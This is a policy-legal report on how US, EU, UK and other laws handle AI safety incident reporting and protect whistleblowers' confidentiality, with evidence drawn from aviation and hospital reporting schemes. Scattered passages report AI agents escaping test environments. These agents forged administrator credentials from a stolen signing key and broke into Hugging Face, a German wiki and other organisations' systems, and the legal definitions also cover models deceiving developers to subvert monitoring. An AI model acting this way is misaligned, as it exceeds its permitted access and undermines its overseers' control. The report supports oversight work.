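The confirmation on Thursday almost certainly gives the company a reasonable belief, so New York's deadline would pass on Sunday, two days before the committee meets. The company might argue that the word "or" in New York's law lets it count from the committee's decision instead. Under that reading, the words about reasonable belief would have no effect, so a court would be unlikely to accept it.

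Now suppose the team finds at 8 p.m. on Saturday, March 6, that one of the outside machines controls the chemicals at a water treatment plant and that the model can still reach it. The company must tell the police or another suitable authority by 8 p.m. on Sunday. This 24-hour period starts four days after the engineer's message and ends well before California's ordinary deadline.

New York's 72-hour deadline also makes it harder to protect the reporter's identity. With 15 days, a company can collect logs and interview several people, so that nobody outside the safety team can tell whose message came first. In 72 hours it may have little evidence besides her message, and it may have to question her in view of her colleagues.

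### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York define a reportable incident the same way, according to Counsel Stack for California and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* for New York. The definition covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), theft or alteration of the weights, and loss of control of a frontier model, if any of these results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) that has come about.

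The definition also includes some events that harm nobody. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Oddly, these thresholds would require a company to report losing control of a model if one person broke an arm as a result, but might not require it to report a model that broke into dozens of another company's servers and injured nobody. The 24-hour duty has the same weakness because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk. A developer that had lost control of a model and feared for people's lives might have no duty under these laws to warn anyone before the first injury, unless the model had also deceived it.

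KQED concluded that the July 2026 break-in fell outside the definition. That is convincing for theft of weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the threshold. It is less convincing for deception, which doesn't require an injury. According to OpenAI, its agents obtained a signing key on July 13 and used it to forge administrator credentials. The evaluation tested whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive their developer. The agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, during training.

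OpenAI could reply that getting past a security control is not the same as deceiving the company, and that the break-in did not demonstrate a risk on the scale of 50 deaths. A regulator would probably point out that the company itself described the incident as a "warning shot" about loss of control. No court appears to have decided the question. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake.

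The engineer's own near miss is an easier case, since her model deceived nobody and did no harm.

California's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition. In the text on FindLaw, it covers any foundation model, including those too small to be frontier models, and it counts theft of weights that causes only property damage. An employee who guards a smaller model's weights can therefore be a covered employee, even though SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models to the state.

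### OpenAI's voluntary scheme

When an event falls outside the legal definition of a reportable event, the public usually learns about it only if the developer chooses to disclose it. After OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required the company to disclose such incidents, and quoted a call to expand the laws so that the public would learn of future incidents at any company.

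OpenAI published its own scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, 2026. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. It set no deadline for complex cases. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case. The track with no deadline is meant particularly for cases that involve third parties, so the engineer's near miss at the university would probably have no publication deadline either.

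Even so, the targets are a large improvement on what OpenAI had been doing. It released six cases with the framework, and Financial Express gives discovery dates from April 16 to August 9, so the company had known about them for 38 to 153 days. All of those delays are longer than twelve business days, which is about two and a half weeks. OpenAI said it had often waited to collect several cases into one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

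Technical staff decide which cases become public, and OpenAI can miss its own targets without breaking a law. The scheme is also riskier for the reporter's anonymity than a state filing, because OpenAI's published reports are supposed to explain how it discovered the behaviour, which neither state requires in a notice. If only one person was watching a training run, "an employee noticed" could be enough for her colleagues to identify her.

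### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. According to the post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

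The July break-in would clearly meet that description, and the engineer's near miss might. The message board inside OpenAI's own systems would not, because it did not involve a third party's security. A duty to monitor would not by itself oblige a developer to report what it found. To close the gap, legislators would also have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it, and some people doubted its motives for asking California for more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the protections might still be necessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised the company's conduct over the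 bill, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. It was unclear whether the Legislature had time to act in the last days of its session, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### How older systems combine a duty with a promise

Some industries keep separate channels for mandatory and confidential reports. American nuclear operators must report listed events to the NRC, which publishes those reports, while INPO circulates its own analysis among its members in confidence. Telling INPO first does not relieve an operator of its duty to report to the NRC. The Air Force does much the same when it conducts two investigations of one crash, one public and one confidential.

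Other systems keep the reporter's name confidential but not the facts reported. When a doctor's message starts a drug company's 15-day deadline, the company must send the account to the FDA, but neither the company nor the FDA may give the doctor's name to outsiders who demand it. This arrangement would suit AI well, since the state notices already leave out the reporter's name, but the states have no rule against revealing it.

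People who report aviation accidents or crimes to NASA get no confidentiality, and aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately. Pilots can accept this because they can usually tell an accident from a near miss: in an accident, someone died or was badly hurt, or the aircraft was substantially damaged. An AI engineer would find it much harder to judge whether a model's deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If her confidentiality depended on that question, she couldn't know before reporting whether her name would stay secret.

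### *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*

A Florida case shows what can happen when the same document is both required by law and covered by a promise of confidentiality. In 2004 Florida voters adopted Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gives patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". The following year Congress passed the patient safety act, which created a federal privilege against disclosure.

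Jean Charles sued Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville for malpractice on behalf of his sister and asked for its records of adverse incidents under Amendment 7. The hospital handed over some "occurrence reports", the forms staff complete when something goes wrong, but withheld others because it had placed them in its federal reporting system. According to Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*, Charles argued that the act protects only documents created solely to report to a patient safety organisation, not those that serve two purposes.

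The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce the reports. In 2015 an appeals court reversed, holding that a document kept only in the federal system was privileged and that federal law overrode Amendment 7. The Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision on January 31, 2017. According to Midpage's summary, *Jean Charles, Jr., etc. v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc., etc* (2017), records that state law requires a hospital to create or keep do not become privileged when the hospital puts them in the federal system. Congress had preserved state record-keeping duties, and a voluntary federal scheme could coexist with them.

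In its petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) argued that Florida was overriding Congress's definition by treating documents as separate from the federal system when they were inside it. This is a serious objection, because a state could remove more and more documents from the privilege by requiring hospitals to keep them. But if states could not do this, a hospital could hide any record the state required by choosing where to store it. On October 2, 2017, the justices declined to hear the case, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

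The ruling binds only Florida's courts, but Kentucky's highest court reached a similar conclusion about state-required reports in 2016. In *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, written for the American Medical Association, Parks warned that losing the protection in malpractice cases can stifle the sharing of incident reports. A hospital can reduce the risk by writing one document to meet the state's reporting requirement and another, with its candid analysis, for the patient safety organisation.

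AI developers have no such federal privilege. If Congress created one, the engineer's two pages would be better protected than the hospital's forms, because SB 53 requires her employer to report an event but doesn't require it to keep her account. That advantage would shrink if the company attached her pages to its state filing. It would also shrink if the company's published safety framework promised to keep staff reports as its record of incidents, since SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework. To keep her report confidential, the company should have someone else write the filing from the logs.

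### Should sharing a report trigger a duty?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to keep confidential exchanges separate from legal reporting. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting requirements. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, because it thinks a broad legal duty would bury serious reports among trivial ones.

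One objection is that this could hide reportable events. Six competitors might discuss a model's escape among themselves without the state or the public knowing. If information received through the exchange did not count as discovery, a company could learn there that someone had stolen its own model's weights and injured people with them, and not report it.

Current state laws make no exception for information from an exchange, but the Forum has less reason to worry about them than its argument suggests. A developer must report only incidents involving its own frontier models, so hearing about a rival's incident creates no duty to report. A company that shares its own incident already knows about it, so its reporting deadline had probably started before it told anyone. But a dated message to competitors would make it very hard for the company to claim later that it had not yet discovered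 the incident when it sent the message, and a lawyer might well advise against sending it for that reason.

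## How do European and other legal systems answer?

European law protects the name of someone who reports a danger at an AI company more firmly than most American law does, but journalists can still request the contents of the report. The European Union has closed aviation safety reports to the public entirely, and its highest court upheld that rule in 2024. The EU's AI Act contains no such rule. Britain, Canada and Australia have statutes protecting what people tell accident investigators, but courts in all three can order disclosure in some cases. No published decision from any of these places appears to concern an AI staff safety report.

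### Incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Since August 2025 they have had to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadlines. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls the code's commitment on serious incidents the EU's most operationally detailed text on the subject.

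Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or runs inside a medical device. They report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. The time limit runs from when the company, or in some cases its customer, becomes aware of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. A company may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

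| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable general-purpose models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it probably covers no systems yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 55 kept its original date.

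The engineer's near miss would probably fall outside both duties. The act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm (quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73), and her near miss caused no such harm. It might count as a cybersecurity breach under the code, but hardly a serious one.

When a company must report, several authorities soon hold copies. A national authority that receives a report under Article 73 must notify the Commission immediately. A company that made both the model and the system built on it will usually report instead to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the company's home country or in the country of its legal representative.

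According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of information obtained in that work, "in accordance with Union or national law". The article lists the interests this should protect "in particular": business secrets, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. A reporter's identity is not on the list, although the words "in particular" leave room for it.

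Article 78 lets authorities request only the data they strictly need and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. These limits could help a staff member who files a report more than the general duty of confidentiality does. But the article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. If a report reached an American agency this way, FOIA would govern that copy.

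### Asking the Commission for a report

Because Article 78 defers to other EU law, a request for a report held by the AI Office falls under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to FOIA. Any EU citizen or resident may ask for a document that the Commission wrote or received, and the Commission has 15 working days to answer. A requester who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court.

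Some of the regulation's exceptions are absolute. The Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine public security or an individual's privacy, however much the public might benefit. If release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, it must refuse "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers business information, has no such override. A European journalist can therefore argue that the danger described in a safety report outweighs the developer's wish for secrecy, but that argument would fail under Exemption 4.

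If the engineer had sent her two pages to the AI Office, the Commission would have good grounds to remove her name and her colleague's. Since the Court of Justice decided *Commission v Bavarian Lager* in 2010, a requester who wants names has had to show why they are necessary. The public-security exception would probably cover the flaw in the software mirror until the company had fixed it. Her opinion that managers were rushing the tests would be much harder to withhold once any investigation had ended.

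Public bodies must also give reasons for refusing a request. In *Naass and Sea-Watch v Frontex* (2024), a sea-rescue organisation had asked the EU's border agency for records of a surveillance flight over the Mediterranean. The agency refused on public security grounds, and the EU General Court annulled part of that refusal, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court partially annuls decision by Frontex*.

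Sometimes the Commission can withhold documents without justifying each refusal separately. The EU's courts presume that releasing anything from the file of a merger, cartel or state-aid case would harm the investigation, and the requester must prove otherwise. The AI Office could ask for the same presumption, since it too investigates companies and can lead the Commission to fine them. The best precedent against such a presumption is *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), in which a drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a clinical study report that the company had submitted to get its product approved. The Court of Justice refused to presume that such reports are confidential, and the company lost because it had not shown specifically how release would harm it. An incident report that a developer files by law looks more like that study report than like a cartel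 file, at least until the Commission opens a case.

National authorities' copies come under their own countries' access laws, so the same report could be secret in one capital and public in another.

### The reports about flight MH17

The nearest decided case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024), concerned safety reports about a war zone. On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing 298 people. In January 2018, two Dutch companies from the broadcaster RTL asked their government what it had known. Their request included the 2014 reports about Ukraine in ECCAIRS, the software in which EU countries store reports of aviation hazards and accidents.

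The infrastructure minister found three reports about Ukrainian airspace in the Dutch database. He did not check whether other countries had filed any. He refused to release the three, relying on Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on reporting aviation "occurrences", and later on a Dutch law that says data from such reports "are not made public". A district court upheld the refusal in 2019. On appeal, the Dutch Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed a complete ban on disclosure.

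Article 15 of the regulation left room for doubt, because it requires countries to ensure the "appropriate confidentiality" of occurrence details, and "appropriate" suggests that some details might be less confidential than others. The broadcasters also invoked freedom of expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, and the special role of the press as a watchdog. They argued that even if the ban stood for everyone else, journalists should get some information about an event of such public importance.

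In *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments. It read "appropriate" as describing the measures that protect confidentiality, not the degree of confidentiality. Article 15 also forbids countries from making the information available for any purpose except aviation safety. The ban therefore covers everything the authorities hold about an occurrence under the regulation, including their own analysis. Neither the public nor the media has a right to any of it "in any form".

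The judges accepted that this limits freedom of information but found the limit proportionate, for two main reasons. First, journalists remain free to investigate through other sources. Second, some information can still reach the public. The authorities may release anonymised reports, a court or other competent body may order disclosure after an accident investigation if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations, and investigators must publish a final report.

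The weakness in this reasoning is that every official route to disclosure depends on an authority's decision. The broadcasters wanted to find out what their government knew, and the ruling let that government decide whether to tell them. The judges also did not ask for evidence that pilots and controllers would report less if the press could read three old reports. They relied on the regulation's stated aims and on earlier rulings that people who give information to supervisors need to trust them. American courts accepted the same claim about air-crash witnesses on similarly thin evidence.

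The Dutch media also lost under the separate European Convention on Human Rights. In April 2026 the European Court of Human Rights let the Netherlands withhold minutes of ministerial meetings and internal cabinet reports about the MH17 disaster, according to Dutch News' *Government can keep MH17 cabinet papers secret, court rules* (2026).

The Commission could cite *RTL Nederland* if a journalist asked for AI incident reports, but the comparison would give it limited support, because the aviation regulation expressly replaces the ordinary access rules for the EU's central database of reports and the AI Act has no similar provision. Article 78 is closer to the secrecy rule for financial supervisors. The Court of Justice interpreted that rule in *Baumeister* (2018), after a defrauded investor asked the German regulator for its file on the firm responsible. The court held that information in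 such a file is confidential only if it is not already public and its release would probably harm the person who supplied it, a third party or the supervisory system. It added that business secrets generally lose their protection after five years. An AI report is more likely to get this partial protection than the complete protection given to aviation reports.

### Protecting the person who reports

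Regulation 376/2014 restricts public access to aviation safety reports while protecting the people who file them. Captains, air traffic controllers, aircraft mechanics and others must report significant hazards within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which must tell the national authority within 72 hours of learning of them. A voluntary scheme covers other people and lesser hazards. National databases may not contain anyone's personal details. Before a country publishes an individual report, it must also remove the organisation's name and anything else that would let readers infer who was involved.

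The protection covers the people a report mentions as well as its author. Authorities may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach they learned of only from a report, unless criminal law requires it. Employers may not use a report to punish staff except for wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. European regulators call this a "just culture".

If AI had the same arrangement, the engineer would have to report the escape, and the colleague who loosened the network rule would usually be protected from punishment. The engineer would then have less reason to hide her name from him. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but it does not require individual staff to report hazards, and it does not protect the colleagues they name.

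AI staff in Europe rely instead on the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The directive requires public authorities and private employers with at least 50 workers to run confidential reporting channels. Under Article 16, as reproduced by Better Regulation, nobody beyond the authorised staff may learn the reporter's identity, or any information from which it could be deduced, without the reporter's explicit consent. EU countries must penalise people who break this rule. In the United States, usually no statute backs an employer's promise to keep reports to its own hotline confidential.

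The exception covers investigations by national authorities and court proceedings, where a law may require disclosure of the reporter's identity if this is "necessary and proportionate", including to protect the rights of defence of the person she accuses. The authority must normally warn her first and explain its reasons in writing. If the colleague were prosecuted for loosening the rule and the company's logs showed that he did it, his lawyers could defend him without knowing who complained. But if the case rested on her word, a court would find it hard to keep her name from them.

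The directive is also limited to reports of actual or suspected breaches of EU law, so someone who reports a hazard or near miss without suspecting that anyone broke a rule may get no protection from it.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened its own channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to AI providers, and officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who is answering. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

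The directive binds EU countries but not the Commission, so the AI Office adopted the directive's confidentiality standard voluntarily. Three staff members receive the reports and need the reporter's consent to share her identity with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which had advised on the channel's policies, called this unprecedented for an EU body but said it could not verify the protections in practice. An office policy could not override a court order, so reporting anonymously is safer.

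A Californian engineer can use the channel too, though AIWI warns that the directive would not protect her from retaliation. Even if her name stays secret, her information could be used in a case against her employer. In cases about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the 2026 amendments deny the accused company access to confidential information in the file, but let the office disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

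### Lawsuits in the EU

European courts have nothing like American discovery, and a claimant usually has to identify the particular document she wants. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI, will change this for some injuries caused by products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges must protect trade secrets, but the directive makes no exception for staff safety reports. Only individuals can claim under it, so the university in the engineer's case could not use it.

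### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these rules may come from the summer's escapes. In October 2026 the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about incidents involving their agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission was interested in the Hugging Face break-in and in Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude had gained access to three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company had received two requests by the time the replies arrived on November 24, and that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected European companies.

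On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

The companies' best defence is that the act does not cover what happened. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and another clause excludes testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission can also point out that Article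 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale.

Whether the act covers internal testing matters to staff because the Whistleblower Directive protects reports about breaches of it. If the act does not cover internal testing, an employee who reports an escape during a test has to show that she reasonably believed it did. On the Commission's reading, the engineer's near miss might fall under the act if the intrusion was into a university network in Leuven, but not if the network was in Los Angeles.

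Any staff reports that the companies attached to their answers are now Commission documents, and a journalist could request them. The Commission would almost certainly reply that release would harm its inquiry, and that argument would be stronger once it had opened proceedings.

### Britain

A promise of confidentiality counts for more under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 than under the American act. Section 41 exempts information that a public authority obtained from someone else if publishing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. Courts ask whether the information is confidential by nature, whether the recipient took on a duty of confidence, and usually whether disclosure would harm the person who confided it. An official's promise can create that duty, but it cannot make trivial or already public information confidential. The claim also fails if the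 public interest justifies publication, as it might if the report showed that a developer was concealing a serious danger.

The act applies to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, because the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Section 41 would suit both the engineer's letter and a near-miss report that a developer gave the institute in confidence. A separate exemption for personal data would usually protect the engineer's name.

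The institute could not use section 41 for its own test results, because it did not obtain them from anyone else. It would have to rely on section 43, which covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to damage someone's commercial interests. Section 43 also requires the institute to show that the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. No published ruling appears to have applied either section to an AI incident report.

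As in the United States, these exemptions do not stop a court from ordering disclosure. The leading case on informants' names is *D v NSPCC* (1977). Someone had wrongly told a children's charity that a mother was beating her baby, and the mother sued to learn who it was. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let the charity keep the name secret because people who fear exposure might not report child abuse, just as they might not inform the police of a crime. The judges stressed that the promise of confidentiality was not enough by itself. An AI safety body could make the same argument, and it would be stronger if Parliament had given that body a legal role, as it had the charity.

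In accident investigations, British law has tended to protect what people said and release what machines recorded. After a helicopter crash in Norfolk killed four people in March 2014, the coroner ordered the Air Accidents Investigation Branch to hand over the cockpit recording, and it refused. In 2016 the High Court ruled that the coroner had no power to demand the recording. Only the High Court could order its release, after weighing the benefits of release against the harm to future investigations. EU judges later cited this test in *RTL Nederland*. The High Court added that a coroner should not repeat the investigators' work without credible evidence that it was incomplete or flawed.

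The same court applied that test to the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, in which a vintage jet killed 11 people. The police wanted film from cockpit cameras and the pilot's statements to investigators. The judges released the film but not the statements, because people would be less candid with investigators if the police could read their answers. On that reasoning, a British court would be much more willing to release the engineer's logs than her account of what went wrong, provided a law like the aviation rules covered her.

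England has gone further in health care, where the Health and Care Act 2022 created an independent body to investigate patient-safety incidents and gave it a "safe space" in which staff can speak without their words reaching employers, regulators or the press. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime, and because a statute forbids release, the Freedom of Information Act does not require it. Investigators may still act on a serious and continuing danger to patients. The High Court can order disclosure, but only if the interests of justice outweigh the risk of deterring future witnesses and slowing safety improvements. A 2025 review for the government recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Staff might well find it harder to trust a safe space inside the regulator, whatever the statute provides.

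### Canada and Australia

Canada's Supreme Court has upheld an order to release a protected recording. In March 2015 an Air Canada jet landed short of the runway in a snowstorm at Halifax, injuring many people on board. Passengers sued the airline, the manufacturer Airbus and others. Airbus asked for the cockpit voice recording, which is privileged by statute unless a court finds that the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. The Transportation Safety Board objected. The trial judge listened to the recording in private, found that it would fill gaps in the pilots' memories, and ordered its release to the parties under conditions that kept it from the public.

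In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v Carroll-Byrne* (2022), the majority upheld the order, with two judges dissenting. It also rejected the board's claim that it was entitled to argue its case to the judge without the other parties present. A litigant who wants a recording still has to show that the evidence is important and hard to get elsewhere. But the decision shows how a balancing test can work against a witness, because gaps in the pilots' memory increased the court's need for the recording.

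The same Canadian statute protects people who file voluntary safety reports more strongly than it protects cockpit voice recordings. It does not have judges apply a balancing test to these reports. If the board's rules shield a reporter's identity, that identity is privileged, and nobody may use the report against the reporter in legal or disciplinary proceedings.

Australia's Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003 makes witness statements and investigators' notes "restricted information", and an official who discloses them without authority can go to prison for up to two years. In a civil lawsuit, the court can consider releasing them only if the Australian Transport Safety Bureau first certifies that disclosure is not likely to interfere with any investigation. The court must then decide whether the public interest in justice outweighs the harm to future investigations.

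These Canadian and Australian statutes would apply to an AI developer's employee only if the incident involved a kind of transport they cover. They would protect an engineer who told Australian investigators why her company's software had misrouted a train, but not one whose model had reached a university's network.

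## Does confidentiality bring in more reports, and what does it cost?

Confidentiality probably brings in more reports, but the best evidence comes from schemes that also protected people from punishment. Nobody has measured how much of the increase came from confidentiality alone. There is even less evidence that confidential schemes make an industry safer. Confidentiality also has disadvantages, mostly for people outside the industry.

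### Denmark before and after 2001

Danish pilots used to report hazards voluntarily, without protection from prosecution or any assurance that their reports would be kept from the press. In 1997 Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what the reports contained. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, one of its directors wrote in *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007).

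This comes closest to testing the effect of publicity alone, since the rules on punishment apparently stayed the same. But it compares only two years in one small country, and the authority had a reason to blame the disclosure law because it was already discussing a replacement system with the transport ministry.

Parliament unanimously approved that system in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots, controllers and aircraft mechanics must now report hazards and can be fined for failing to. Their reports are exempt from the freedom-of-information law, and breaching their confidentiality is an offence. People who report an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined over it, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

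In the first year of Denmark's confidential reporting system, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group that wrote guidance on reporting. That 65-fold rise overstates the change, because the 15 earlier reports were apparently all of "losses of separation", in which aircraft come too close together, and reports of these roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50. The other 930 or so described events that controllers had not been reporting. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

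These figures are good evidence that reporting increased, but they cannot show which change caused the increase. Denmark made reporting compulsory, closed the reports to the public and removed most punishment at the same time. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also set up a new investigation department, introduced electronic filing and began telling controllers what had come of their reports. Fear of the fine for not reporting could have been enough to make some controllers report. During Naviair's briefings, though, controllers raised concerns about both confidentiality and punishment.

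A Dutch case suggests that fear of punishment can reduce reporting even when confidentiality does not change. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, said the prosecution had halved the number of incident reports.

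It is harder to tell whether the Danish law made flying safer. After the first reports revealed many cases in which aircraft nearly entered a runway by mistake, the authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures for private aircraft show 23 such "runway incursions" in 2002 and 52 in 2003, then a steady fall to 9 in 2006. The campaign may well have worked, but it may also have prompted more reports in 2003, which would make the later fall look steeper.

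The number of reports depends on both how many incidents happen and how many people report them. Lofquist, who studied Norway's air navigation provider for three years, considers incident and accident counts a poor guide to safety while an organisation is changing. ACSF, a foundation that runs a reporting programme for charter airlines, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). It suggested that the weather, better safety or lower participation might explain the drop.

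### NASA's fifty years of reports

NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it to the reporter, received about 400 reports a month when it opened in 1976. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The total number of reports has since passed 2.3 million.

Confidentiality can't explain that growth, because NASA offered it from the start. Meanwhile, air traffic grew, over 99% of reports now arrive electronically, and NASA's total includes reports forwarded from airlines' own programmes. When the pandemic grounded flights in 2020, reports fell by 39% in a year, although NASA's promise of confidentiality hadn't changed. There is also no earlier national system to compare NASA's with. The figures do show that people will keep using a confidential system for decades, which would be unlikely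 if NASA had a record of exposing them.

The better evidence of its value is specific fixes. In 2023, for example, NASA alerted the FAA that two charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA agreed that the charts conflicted and said they should be corrected within weeks. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, but its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

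NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the one for aviation. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted recipient were not enough to persuade most employers to take part.

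### Hospitals and legal protection

No published study appears to have compared hospitals' reporting rates before and after a law protected the reports, so the effect of the 2005 US patient safety act on reporting is unknown. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. Those answers are predictions of their own behavior, and the physicians had little reason to say no.

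In interviews for *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, officials and hospital representatives said reporting was low partly because staff doubted that reports stayed confidential. One interviewee wanted a law to make reporting safe for hospitals, but the interviews did not measure whether such a law would work.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found that English hospitals whose staff thought reports were treated confidentially tended to report somewhat more. This correlation does not show that confidentiality caused the difference, because well-run hospitals may both protect their staff and encourage reporting. English regulators have used reporting data to judge hospitals' safety, but the study found no significant link between hospitals' reporting rates and their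 death rates.

### What AI staff say they would do

The evidence about AI companies is weaker. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

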